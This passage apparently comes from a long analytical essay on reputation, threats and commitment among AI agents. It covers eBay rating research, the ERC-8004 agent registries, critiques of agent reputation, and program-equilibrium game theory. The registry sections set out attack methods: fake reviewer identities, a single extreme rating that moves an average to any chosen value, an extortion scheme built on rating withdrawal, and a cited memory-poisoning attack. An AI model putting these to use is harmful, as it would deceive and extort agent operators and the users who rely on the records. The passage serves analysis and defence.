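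Filippas, Horton and Golden found in their work on reputation inflation that scores can also rise when quality doesn't. If almost every seller has a top score, the scores no longer help buyers choose. More detail doesn't necessarily fix a weak rating system. In a model by Dellarocas, publishing a seller's detailed history is no more efficient than publishing totals of recent positive and negative ratings.

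Sellers can also improve their own records. Cabral and Hortacsu, in the 2004 version of *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, describe how a member can "buy" a reputation by collecting good ratings as a buyer before starting to sell. Resnick and Zeckhauser mention that sellers might ask friends for praise. A language model can now write any number of convincing comments. But since 2000 eBay has accepted ratings only from the two parties to a sale, so a fake rating there also requires a sale.

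Even an unreliable rating system may keep sellers honest if they believe it works. Resnick and Zeckhauser suspect that few members in 1999 knew how rarely buyers complained. Sellers who expected a bad rating for every fraud would have acted as if that were true. Software agents that could analyse the whole record might be harder to deter this way, because they could estimate the real chance of a complaint.

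### The price of a new name

A seller with a ruined record can try to start again under another name. In 1999 this took little more than a new email address, though eBay later made it harder. Friedman and Resnick argued in 2001 that when names are this easy to replace, established members will stay honest only if newcomers are at a disadvantage. Resnick and Zeckhauser call this disadvantage *initiation dues*. It can be a fee, lower prices or difficulty finding buyers.

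A short calculation shows why. Suppose an established seller can gain an extra $g$ by cheating once, then drop the old name. As a newcomer, the seller would earn $D$ less in the next period than under a good established name. If the seller values the next period at a fraction $d$ of the present one, cheating doesn't pay as long as

$$dD \ge g.$$

If a seller gains 2 from fraud and $d$ is 0.9, newcomers must be at least 2.2 worse off than established sellers to deter the fraud. If buyers treated both groups equally well, $D$ would be zero and any profitable fraud would be worth committing.

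Honest newcomers lose this amount too, because buyers can't tell them from returning cheats. The loss persists even if nobody cheats. In the postcard experiment, the discount was about $1.20 on a typical lot of $15. If it lasted for 20 sales, starting again would cost a seller roughly $24. That would deter someone from taking payment for one lot of postcards and not sending it, but not from selling a fake watch for $500.

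The same argument applies to a reputation for refusing demands. In the earlier calculation, a target facing 19 later challengers who all acted on the log gained 73 by refusing a demand. If the target could concede and return under a new name, it would escape those later demands unless challengers also made demands of unknown agents. A recorded concession can hurt a target only to the extent that challengers treat newcomers worse than targets with a history of refusals.

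The dues would also be more wasteful than a new seller's discount, which gives the buyer as much as the seller loses. When a challenger tests a new target that turns out to be tough, the target loses 7, the challenger loses 4 and nobody gains anything.

### From bad sellers to weak targets

The price premium and the drop in sales after a first complaint show that strangers use a public record, but they are evidence about honesty and quality. Buyers avoid a seller with complaints, whereas a challenger that reads about a target's concession has a reason to approach. The seller then gets fewer chances to earn good ratings. The target may get plenty of chances to refuse, which could repair its record if later readers are willing to believe that it has changed.

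The disputes over ratings are closer to the confrontations AI agents might face, because one side threatens the other, which must decide whether to yield. They suggest that the parties shouldn't write the record themselves. If software logged each demand, threat and payment automatically, missing or inflated ratings would matter much less, and no agent could punish another with an invented complaint. The parties could still bargain over deleting an entry, so they shouldn't be able to remove it, either alone or by agreement.

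## Public registries of agent reputation and the problem of identity

eBay decides who can open an account and who can rate whom, and it keeps the record itself. AI agents that work for different firms have no such company between them, so developers are building public registries where any agent can look up any other. The main example is ERC-8004, a technical standard for Ethereum. Ethereum is a public blockchain, meaning a ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single operator can quietly rewrite it. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed the standard as a way for agents to choose partners in other organisations without knowing them beforehand. The first registries went live in January 2026.

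Nobody can delete an entry from these registries, which removes one weakness of eBay's system. But a reader cannot easily tell whether an entry is true or which agent it describes.

### What the registries store

ERC-8004 defines three registries. People and agents write to them from an *address*, a kind of account that anyone can create for almost nothing.

| Registry | Who writes to it | What the ledger holds | What a reader can check |
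|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's owner | A numbered token, its owner's address and a link to a description | Which address controls the token |
| Reputation | Anyone except the agent's owner and operators | A number, up to two labels and whether the reviewer has withdrawn the rating | Which address posted the rating |
| Validation | A validator, at the owner's request | A result and a digital fingerprint of the work | Depends on the validator's method |

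The token in the identity registry links to a file that names the agent, describes what it does and lists where others can reach it. If the file is on an ordinary web server, the owner can edit it without leaving a trace on the ledger. According to Ethereum's specification, cryptography can tie the file to the token but can't guarantee that the advertised abilities work or are harmless.

A rating can include a link to a longer review and a payment receipt, but both are optional. In the first draft, an agent had to authorise a client before the client could rate it. The current version dropped this rule, so an agent can't block ratings from dissatisfied clients, but those who never dealt with the agent can rate it too. eBay avoids both problems because it has a record of who took part in each sale.

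Validators are meant to provide stronger evidence. A validator might repeat the agent's work and lose a deposit for reporting falsely, or rely on secure hardware that proves which code ran. But the owner chooses the validator and could pick a lenient one. Singh (2026) reports in *What is ERC-8004?* that the developers have withdrawn the validation registry for rework. In September 2026 the standard was still a draft, although the other two registries were running on more than twenty networks.

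The three registries contain other people's opinions of an agent rather than records of its actions, so they are not logs in the sense used so far. They also have no standard entry for a threat or a concession.

### How much of the record is real

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. To look for fake reviewers, they traced where each reviewer's address got its first funds and flagged addresses that shared a source.

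| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as likely fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once the flagged ones are gone | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

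Shared funding doesn't prove common control, since one company could fund addresses for many unrelated users. But Xiong and colleagues also found reviewers working through long lists of agents and giving them the same scores and labels, which looks more like a program than independent customers. If their flags are right, only about 7% of agents on Base and about 1% on BNB Smart Chain had any genuine ratings.

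The earliest registrations were even more concentrated. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found that the first 10,000 agents all appeared within eight hours and belonged to 394 addresses. Ten of those addresses held about half the agents. A single reviewer wrote 66% of the ratings that Liu collected for this group.

The registries have kept growing. In October 2026, ASPERN, a website that tracks automated investment and agent payments, reported 941,317 registrations under ERC-8004, of which 22% had a readable description. Of the 2,579 agent hosts it contacted, 683 answered. These are the site's own counts and cover different networks from the May study, so they don't reliably show how fast real use has grown.

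### Fake reviewers and abandoned names

In a *Sybil attack*, one person controls many identities that look independent. The rule against rating one's own agent doesn't prevent this, because an owner can create a second address and rate the agent from there. Two owners can also get around the rule by agreeing to praise each other's agents.

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, cite a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no useful reputation score can resist fake identities if it treats all identities alike. An attacker can build a fake copy of the whole network of endorsements. The copy of the most trusted member then has the same endorsements as the original, so it must get the same score. A reader therefore has to start from something outside the network, such as a few reviewers it already trusts.

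ERC-8004's basic summary is much easier to manipulate, because it is a plain average and ratings have almost no upper or lower limit. If an agent has $n$ ratings with an average of $m$, one further rating of

$$v = (n+1)\tau - nm$$

moves the average to any chosen value $\tau$. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. Posting a rating on Base typically cost $0.0027. Capping ratings at 100 would help only a little, since the median agent needs just one more top rating to reach an average of 90.

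Cheap ratings also make extortion easy. An attacker could ruin an agent's average with a low rating, then offer to withdraw the rating for a fee. Withdrawal would restore the average because the summary ignores withdrawn ratings. The agent, as the target, could concede by paying. Unlike a private refund on eBay, a payment on a public blockchain just before the withdrawal would be visible to later attackers, unless the owner paid from an unknown address. But the threat is weak if readers ignore ratings from strangers, as the specification advises.

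Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, limiting each reviewer's influence and requiring proof of a real interaction, such as a payment receipt. Receipts suit a reputation for honesty, because a sale involves a payment. They are much less useful for a reputation for resolve, because a refusal involves no payment and a receipt for a concession doesn't show whether it was made under threat. To prove a refusal, the target would need a demand signed by the challenger, who has little reason to sign one.

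A target could therefore invent challengers and record that it refused their demands, while a rival could invent a concession by the target to attract challengers to it. Readers who know this will give such entries little weight. In the earlier count, a target gains $4qm - 3$ by refusing when a share $q$ of its $m$ later challengers act on the log. With 100 later challengers, refusing leaves the target worse off if fewer than about one in 133 of them act on the log. Fabricated entries could push the share below that level even when the log is very public.

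The record is weaker still if agents can abandon their names, because a bad record then hurts an agent only if newcomers are worse off than established agents. Singh warns that under ERC-8004 an owner can also sell an old identity with a clean history, and the buyer receives its reputation along with the token. A buyer could therefore look resolute without having refused anyone.

### What a record is about

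Even a true registry entry is useful only if the reader knows what it describes. An agent built on a language model has several parts that its operator can change separately, including the model, the *prompt* (the agent's standing instructions), stored memory, tools and the code that coordinates them.

| What the record is attached to | When it can mislead |
|---|---|
| A name or token | The owner sells it or changes the agent behind it |
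| A model | Operators give the same model different prompts and tools |
| A complete configuration | Any small change creates a new subject with no history |
| A person or firm | The owner runs several different agents, or hides behind another firm |

ERC-8004 uses the first option. A single record for each model would combine many unrelated products, because most of the agents in a 2025 index that Hu and colleagues cite rely on just three model families.

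Other projects focus on the owner. Hu and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues for lasting identifiers, like aircraft tail numbers, that would include an agent's safety certificates, incident history and the identity of its deployer. Constantin (2026) reports in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* that Cerf, one of the internet's founders, is joining a project to show who is responsible for an agent.

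A record of resolve should be attached to whoever decides how to answer a threat. If a firm's managers can step in and pay, a challenger should study the firm's past payments, whichever agent it uses now. If the agent answers within seconds and nobody can overrule it, the agent's configuration matters more than the firm's history. Two firms running the same model with different instructions about ransom demands could then deserve opposite reputations.

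Some researchers propose giving each coding agent a separate record for each type of work, with a note of how rigorously the work was checked, because success at fixing bugs is weak evidence of skill at security audits. By the same reasoning, an agent's ratings for delivering on time shouldn't count as evidence of how it responds to threats.

### The case against agent reputation

Hu and colleagues think the problem goes deeper than choosing the right label. They argue that reputation works for people because a person has one lasting body and can't avoid the consequences of past behaviour. They list eight conditions that a reputation system needs:

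- The same entity persists over time.
- Its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour.
- It takes part in repeated interactions.
- Both the entity and the community remember what happened.
- Others can observe its behaviour or receive reliable reports of it.
- A bad reputation hurts it enough to change what it does.
- A new identity is expensive.
- Others learn from seeing it punished.

They argue that language-model agents fail these conditions for four reasons. An agent has no fixed boundary, because its operator can replace any part and keep the name. Its character is also unstable. In one study they cite, assigning a model a different persona made its output up to six times as toxic, and other research found that models drift from their assigned character in ordinary conversation.

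The third reason is that punishment leaves no lasting trace in the model, because its weights normally stay fixed while it is in use. An operator can attach a separate memory, but can also wipe it, and outsiders may be able to corrupt it. One attack planted false memories with a success rate of 98.2%. Finally, an operator can replace an agent that has a bad reputation with an identical one in seconds.

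Hu and colleagues compare the situation to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory between them. Courts still disagree about how to assign responsibility in such cases. Hu and colleagues consider it even harder to assign responsibility to AI agents, because an agent has no single body that links its different states.

Hu and colleagues also answer several objections. Corporations have no bodies either, but their shareholders can lose money and their executives can go to prison. Hu and colleagues accept that holding operators responsible works for many of today's agents, but they expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents, and to become impossible for agents that nobody owns. Better training might make an agent's character more stable, but it wouldn't prevent copying or secret changes. An agent that kept learning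 could respond to sanctions, but its behaviour would also keep changing, so its old record would predict less.

They propose instead to monitor agents as they act and stop them when they break declared rules. They also propose to bind each identity to a particular configuration and reset its reputation whenever the model, prompt, tools or memory changes.

### Responding to lost business without suffering

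The strongest reply to Hu and colleagues builds on their own account of corporations. If a company can have a reputation because people lose money when it behaves badly, so can an agent with a liable owner. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, whose proposal Hu and colleagues discuss, would create legal entities that AI systems run but people own. Hu and colleagues object that this restructures liability without making the agent itself accountable. That objection matters for theories of blame, but a customer who wants honest service may be satisfied if the owner has a strong reason to fix or replace a dishonest agent.

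An agent also doesn't need to suffer to respond to a loss. The target in Kreps and Wilson's model refuses demands because refusing today raises its expected payoff later. A program instructed to maximise a firm's profit over the next year can refuse for the same reason if it knows that future challengers will read the log. Fixed weights don't prevent this, because the program can work out the consequences again each time.

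Agents may not reason this way. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models playing repeated games responded more to the wording of their prompts than to experience, and failed to learn well even in simple games. Those experiments used earlier models, so they are weak evidence about current agents. But the result about wording is a reason to test an agent's concern for its record before relying on that concern.

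The condition about sanctions also matters less for resolve than for honesty. A community punishes a cheat to make it behave better. Challengers who read about a concession only want to predict whether the target will concede again, and an agent that never learns from experience may be easier to predict. A fixed program that refuses every demand would be the tough type in the chain-store models, even though no punishment could change its behaviour.

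This reply does not answer the objections that an agent's parts can change and that agents are easy to copy. Even if an owner is liable and an agent cares about future profit, the log may describe a policy that no longer exists. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that RepuNet, an experimental reputation system for AI agents, worked when identities lasted and configurations stayed the same. Their argument is therefore strongest against open registries, where neither condition holds.

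### One concession, a thousand copies

Copying makes it easy to escape a bad name, but it can also make each entry in the log more important. In the earlier count, a single target with five later challengers was 2 worse off if it refused and only one in twenty of them acted on the log. Now suppose one firm runs 1,000 copies of that target, each with five more challengers to come, and everyone knows that the copies share a policy. Today's answer then affects 5,000 later encounters, and refusing gains the firm

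$$4 \times 0.05 \times 5{,}000 - 3 = 997.$$

The firm would now want its agents to refuse, even though 95% of challengers ignore the log.

If 1,000 different firms each rent one copy, the incentive to refuse disappears. The firm that faces today's demand still saves 2 by conceding, but the other 999 firms each lose about 1 as a result. Every firm would prefer the others to refuse but might concede when its own turn came. The developer could prevent this by building refusal into the policy and not letting customers change it. Otherwise a customer could add a prompt telling its copy to pay, and challengers would have to guess whether the concession came from the shared policy or from that customer's prompt.

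Copies also make it harder for an agent to keep up a pretence. In the earlier example with errors in 10% of entries, about 50 entries were usually enough to expose a target that conceded to one demand in five. A thousand copies could produce 50 entries before most of the copies had faced a demand. A shared log can't protect copies if their challengers all arrive before anyone has recorded the first answer.

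### When an update makes the log out of date

An update can make old entries irrelevant while the agent's name stays the same. Suppose an update follows each encounter and has a probability $u$ of replacing the policy with an unrelated one. Challengers ignore entries about a policy they know is gone. Today's answer then influences the next challenger with probability $1-u$, the one after that with probability $(1-u)^2$, and so on. Even with an endless line of challengers, it influences only

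$$\frac{1-u}{u}$$

of them on average. For a firm with 1,000 copies, suppose that each copy faces one demand between updates, and that today's demand is the first since the last update. If all challengers read the log, refusing gains the following:

| Chance that an update replaces the policy | Gain with one agent | Gain with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +33 | +39,993 |
| 50% | +1 | +7,993 |
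| 90% | −2.6 | about +4,437 |

A single agent no longer gains by refusing once the chance that an update replaces its policy exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. An agent with 1,000 copies gains by refusing even if almost every update replaces its policy, because the old policy meets so many challengers before the update. The number of challengers between updates therefore matters more than how often updates happen.

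Updates can also take away protection that a target has earned. Suppose past refusals have convinced challengers that a target is 90% likely to be tough. If an update has a 60% chance of replacing its policy with one that is only 10% likely to be tough, their estimate falls to

$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.42,$$

which is low enough for challengers to return. An operator might then delay a useful security fix in order to keep its agent's reputation. After a concession, the same operator would want everyone to believe that it had changed the policy. Challengers should discount such an announcement unless they can verify which policy is running.

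Even an unchanged agent may respond differently to the same request. A developer argued in the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, that this would lead users to see the ratings as flawed. But a log can still show how often an agent refuses demands, and a challenger needs only that rate to decide whether to make one.

Resetting the record after every change, as Hu and colleagues suggest, would stop an agent from benefiting from the reputation of a policy it no longer runs. Taken literally, though, the rule would also apply whenever the agent stored a memory of its latest encounter, so its log might never hold more than one entry. One of the open problems Hu and colleagues list is how large a change must be to require a reset. For confrontations, an operator could reset the record only after changes that affect how the agent responds to threats. In an agent built on a large neural network,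 however, almost any change to the model or prompt might affect those responses.

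## Programs that read each other's source code

A log may describe a policy that its owner has since replaced. Another agent would avoid this problem if it could read the current policy. Game theorists have studied the most favourable case for inspection, in which each program reads all of the other's code before acting and nobody can change the code afterwards.

### Program games

In a *program game*, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs an action. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines a *program equilibrium* as a pair of programs where neither player can gain by switching programs while the other player's program stays the same.

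Most research on program games uses the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld describes a simple version in *49* (Filan, 2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP. Each player either takes 1 for itself (defects) or gives 3 to the other (cooperates). Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. But a player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in an ordinary single encounter both defect.

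In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that readable programs can avoid this outcome. His program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise defects. If one player submits it, the other gets 3 by submitting the same program and at most 1 by submitting anything else. Two players can therefore cooperate even if they have no history and will never meet again. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the same idea to earlier papers by Howard and McAfee.

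Defection is still possible, though, because two programs that always defect also form a program equilibrium. More generally, Duclaux and colleagues prove that if a pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium of the original game, the programs that always take those actions are an equilibrium of the program game.

Tennenholtz's program is also fragile, because one extra space in either player's code makes both programs defect. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld imagines one programmer writing "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another writing "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". These rules mean the same thing, but the two programs would defect against each other. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to work out in advance which ones belong on it.

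Looser checks of a program's code are easier to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which some programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thinks the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

### Searching for a proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program they call FairBot, which bases its choice on what the other program will do rather than how its code is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

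Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although their rule seems circular, since each cooperates only after proving that the other will. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, described a similar pair of programs to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. About 95% wrongly guessed that the proof search would fail and the programs would defect.

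The explanation is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it had a proof, the system can prove the statement itself. This is surprising because a proof system can't generally show that everything it proves is true.

If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" had a proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The proof system can establish this conditional because it follows directly from the code. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, so both programs find it and cooperate.

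Critch and colleagues outline how the underlying proof avoids an endless circle. It starts from a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate." The argument then has three steps:

1. If the programs could verify this sentence, they could also verify that both will cooperate.
2. Verifying that both will cooperate would make them cooperate, so the sentence is true.
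3. The first two steps amount to a verification of the sentence, so the programs cooperate.

Real programs can't search forever, so Critch and colleagues limit the length of the proofs their programs consider. They show that two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. FairBots can also cooperate when their source code differs, even if they are written in different programming languages.

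The outcome depends heavily on what the programs try to prove. Critch and colleagues also study a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other, even though the rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. A proof of the statement "both defect" would make both programs defect, so Löb's theorem applies to that statement too.

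FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but exploits unconditional cooperators. A challenger with the same ability could pick out targets that concede to everyone.

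The main practical difficulty is finding the proofs. The time needed to check every possible proof grows exponentially with proof length, although Critch and colleagues think that programs could save most of this time by trying promising proofs first. A better search may not be enough for agents built on large neural networks. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) warn in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving anything about the output of such a network may be difficult or impossible.

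### Running the other program

A program can also predict another by running it. But if each program begins by running the other, neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this problem with a program that immediately cooperates with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response.

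Suppose two copies of this program meet and $\varepsilon$ is 5%. The first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. At each level, the program has a 5% chance of cooperating outright, which ends the chain. The chain therefore contains 19 simulations on average, and reaches 100 in fewer than 1% of cases. The last program in the chain cooperates and each program above it copies that response, so both players cooperate.

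With the payoffs above, a player that always defects against this program gets on average

$$1 + 3\varepsilon = 1.15,$$

while a player that cooperates gets 3. Cooperating is the better reply as long as $\varepsilon$ is below two thirds.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Tit for tat needs a record of that move, whereas Oesterheld's program generates it by simulation and so can reward cooperation even when the players meet only once.

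Simulation works even on a program that nobody can interpret, as long as the program runs. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), programs that simulate can also cooperate with programs that search for proofs.

Simulation gets harder with more players. If three players each used this kind of program, every simulation would start as many as two more. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, each would start 1.9 on average, so there would be about 600 at the tenth level. Cooper and colleagues avoid this growth by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which the programs use to agree on how many levels to simulate.

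### Threats between readable policies

Readable code helps players in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each can make its cooperation depend on the other's. In a confrontation, the target wants the challenger to know that it will refuse to concede. In the earlier example, the target loses 4 by conceding and 7 by refusing, while the challenger gains 4 from a concession and loses 4 in a conflict.

Oesterheld explains in Filan's interview that if only one side's policy is readable, the situation resembles a game in which that side moves first. A target that installs the policy "refuse every demand" and lets the challenger read it before acting therefore loses nothing. Oesterheld gives the example of a country's rule that it doesn't negotiate with terrorists.

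The challenger can use the same method. If it first installs the policy "make the demand whatever the target's policy is", a target that reads this can no longer prevent the demand, so its best reply is to concede. If both sides install their hard policies without seeing each other's, they end up in conflict.

The target could try to avoid this by making an exception for challengers that can't back down. In the table, the target's payoff comes first:

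| | Target refuses every demand | Target takes the smaller loss once challenged | Target refuses, except when the challenger would make its demand regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger makes its demand regardless | −7, −4 | −4, +4 | −4, +4 |
| Challenger reads the policy and makes its demand only if the target will concede | 0, 0 | −4, +4 | 0, 0 |

The policy with the exception is at least as good for the target as the other two, whatever the challenger does. But it rewards challengers for installing the hard policy, because they then gain 4 instead of nothing.

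Suppose 20 out of 100 challengers make their demand whatever the target's policy is, and the other 80 read the policy first. A target that refuses every demand loses 140 in total, and one that always gives in because that is the smaller loss loses 400. A target that gives in only to challengers who would demand anyway loses just 80, but if the other 80 see this exception and commit to demanding too, the loss rises to 400. Refusing every demand is therefore safer when challengers can adapt to what they read.

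Each developer would like the other to read its policy before choosing their own. If the challenger's developer can't see the target's policy in time, it has to guess the probability $r$ that the target refuses every demand rather than making the exception. As with a target of unknown type, a demand then benefits the challenger on average only if $r$ is below one half, but the uncertainty is now about what the target's developer chose. A developer known for installing "refuse every demand" could deter others from installing hard policies against its agents, so reputation would still matter, but it would be the developer's rather than the agent's.

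### When a policy is unreadable or simulated

If a challenger cannot work out what a target's policy will do, it follows its own default on whether to make the demand, just as a proof-searching program does when it finds no proof.

A challenger that makes its demand only after proving that the target will concede leaves unreadable targets alone, so an ordinary target would benefit from code that is hard to analyse. If the challenger instead makes its demand unless it can prove that the target will refuse, targets that do refuse have a reason to make their code easy to check. Critch and colleagues find a similar incentive in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where their version of FairBot rewards only cooperation that it can verify.

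If challengers use simulation instead, even a target that simply weighs its losses may have reason to refuse. Oesterheld notes in the same interview that a program may have to consider whether it is inside another program's simulation. Suppose a target faces a demand and thinks there is a probability $s$ that the challenger is only simulating it. Refusing in the simulation keeps the challenger away and saves 4, while refusing a real demand loses 3 more than conceding. The target does better by refusing if

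$$4s > 3(1-s),$$

that is, if $s$ is above 3/7, or about 43%. This is not a bluff, because the target would refuse a real demand too. But it protects the target only against challengers that simulate before they act.

### Policies that make conflict less harmful

Clifton's research agenda, in the version published by the Effective Altruism Foundation, offers two ideas for avoiding the worst outcome when both sides can make commitments. In one, each side commits to carrying out its threat only if the other rejects a particular division of what they are fighting over. They avoid conflict if both use the same method to choose a division that each prefers to fighting. This can fail if they use different methods or estimate the payoffs differently.

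The second idea is a *surrogate goal*, something the target doesn't value but acts as if it does. A challenger loses slightly less by threatening the surrogate than by threatening the target's real interests, so a rational challenger chooses the surrogate. If the target refuses and the challenger carries out the threat, the target loses nothing it cares about. In the running example, the target would avoid its loss of 7.

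A surrogate goal works only if challengers believe that the target will respond to threats against the surrogate just as it would to threats against its real interests. Challengers could check this by reading the target's policy. But the target would still concede about as often as before, so a surrogate goal makes conflict less harmful without protecting the target from demands.

### Why readable policies allow good and bad outcomes

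In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) work out which outcomes are possible when each side can make its behaviour depend on the other's commitments. They use the term *commitment device* for anything that chooses an action for its owner based on the device the other side has chosen. Such a device could be a program, a contract or a lawyer.

In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorcing couple can hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate only with other flexible lawyers. It is then an equilibrium for each spouse to hire a flexible lawyer, even though both would be aggressive if they represented themselves.

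Each commitment device must respond to the other device itself, not to the action it produces. Otherwise the two commitments can contradict each other. If two shops each promise to charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices can satisfy both promises.

Kalai and colleagues prove that any two-player game with a finite number of actions has a set of voluntary commitment devices for which every feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs can be reached in equilibrium. Payoffs are *feasible* if the players could get them on average by following some joint plan, which may involve a shared random draw. They are *individually rational* if each player gets at least as much as it could secure when the other tries to minimize its payoff. The devices are voluntary in that either player can still play the original game without making a commitment.

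In their proof, each player's device specifies a joint plan, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both devices name the same plan, the players add their numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to select an outcome from the plan. Neither player can influence the draw alone. If the plans differ, each player takes its fallback action, chosen to keep the other's payoff as low as possible, so a player gains nothing by naming a different plan.

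Tennenholtz had already proved a narrower theorem for programs that make their random choices independently. Sharing random choices can raise payoffs considerably. In one game that Kalai and colleagues analyse, the best equal payoffs rise from 3.125 each under Tennenholtz's theorem to 5 under theirs.

In the running example, the challenger can always secure 0 by staying away, and the target can always limit its loss to 4 by conceding. The theorem then allows any feasible outcome in which the challenger doesn't lose on average and the target loses no more than 4:

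| What the two policies lead to | Target's average payoff | Challenger's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The challenger always stays away | 0 | 0 |
| The target concedes in half of all encounters, and the challenger stays away in the rest | −2 | +2 |
| The target always concedes | −4 | +4 |
| Conflict in 4 of 11 encounters, concession in 4, and no demand in 3 | −4 | 0 |

In the worst of these equilibria, conflict breaks out in about 36% of encounters even though each side reads the other's policy perfectly. The target would be better off if the challenger always stayed away, and the challenger would be no worse off. But if the target alone changes its policy, the challenger's policy always makes the demand, and if the challenger alone changes its policy, the target's policy always refuses.

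Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that so many equilibria make coordination difficult. They compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of possible contracts, where nothing happens unless both sign the same one. Talking beforehand would help, and so might a shared log of how similar agents settled earlier disputes, because it could suggest a plan that each side would expect the other to choose. The log wouldn't need to reveal anything about either agent's character.

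### When the log becomes redundant

Suppose every challenger can read a target's entire policy and work out what the target will do, and nobody can change the policy. If the policy's response depends only on the current demand, a challenger learns nothing new from the log. A hundred recorded refusals wouldn't protect a target whose policy is to concede to the next demand.

An ordinary target can then no longer bluff. In the earlier example with 20 challengers, its average loss rises from 12 to 80 if all of them can see in the target's code that it takes the smaller loss when challenged.

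An ordinary target would therefore prefer to keep its policy secret, but secrecy may reveal that it is ordinary. If a target that always refuses can easily show its policy, challengers have reason to suspect that any target hiding its policy does not always refuse.

Inspection also changes how much the target loses by conceding. With a shared log, a concession loses the target 4 now and another 4 for each later challenger who acts on it. With a fixed and fully understood policy, later challengers already know what the target will do, so each concession loses it only 4. The larger loss comes from installing a policy that concedes. If 100 challengers read that policy, the target loses 400, whether or not anyone keeps a log.

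### When history still matters

A policy may use the log as an input. Tit for tat does this, and so would a target that refuses demands only from challengers who have backed down before. A challenger would have to read both the policy and the log to predict what such a target will do. Agents would still have reason to care what their logs contain, because other agents' policies might depend on them.

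A policy may also depend on facts that only the target knows. Suppose the policy is to refuse if the threat would do less harm than conceding. A challenger that reads this still doesn't know how much harm its threat would do, but it might be able to estimate that from the target's past answers to similar threats.

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* proposes another solution, in which each player's commitments can also determine when it reveals private information. In the equilibria it describes, players reveal what they know and follow a plan that produces the intended payoffs, which can be efficient. If one player deviates, the others punish it and reveal nothing to it. A target could commit to disclosing how harmful a threat would be, but only to challengers whose policies prevent them from exploiting the information.

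Owners may also replace or overrule a policy after a challenger has inspected it. Suppose the policy refuses every demand, but the owner steps in and pays with probability $u$. In the running example, the policy still deters challengers if $u$ is below one half.

The log can help challengers estimate $u$. If a challenger initially considers every value of $u$ between 0 and 1 equally likely, its estimate is one half before any demand and falls to 1/12, or about 8%, after the target has refused ten demands in a row. The refusals are evidence that the owner leaves the policy alone, though they add no information about the policy itself. A single recorded concession would show that the displayed policy doesn't always control the target's behaviour.

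A policy can be completely visible and still too complex to predict. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of increasingly slow versions of FairBot. They report that if a program of the kind they study defects against unconditional defectors, some version of FairBot will be too slow for the two to cooperate.

Even very short programs can be hard to predict. In 2022, Critch and colleagues couldn't prove what would happen if their version of FairBot met the program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection, even though the core of each program is about five lines long. They conjectured that FairBot would defect and the other program would cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question in 2026 with a proof that a computer could check.

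A challenger will rarely have such a proof about a large neural network. The challenger can run the network on test cases, if the owner allows this, or check the log to see how the network responded to real demands. The log is therefore useful again, even though the whole policy is open to inspection.

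## Language models that write programs for others to read

In the theory of program games, researchers wrote the programs by hand and chose ones they could prove theorems about. Language models can now write such programs, read their opponents' programs and revise their own after each match. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well the models do this and whether they come to cooperate. Nobody makes threats in these games, so the results mainly concern cooperation.

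### How well models read code

Reading an opponent's code has proved difficult before. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's source code, the top three finishers ignored that code and played randomly.

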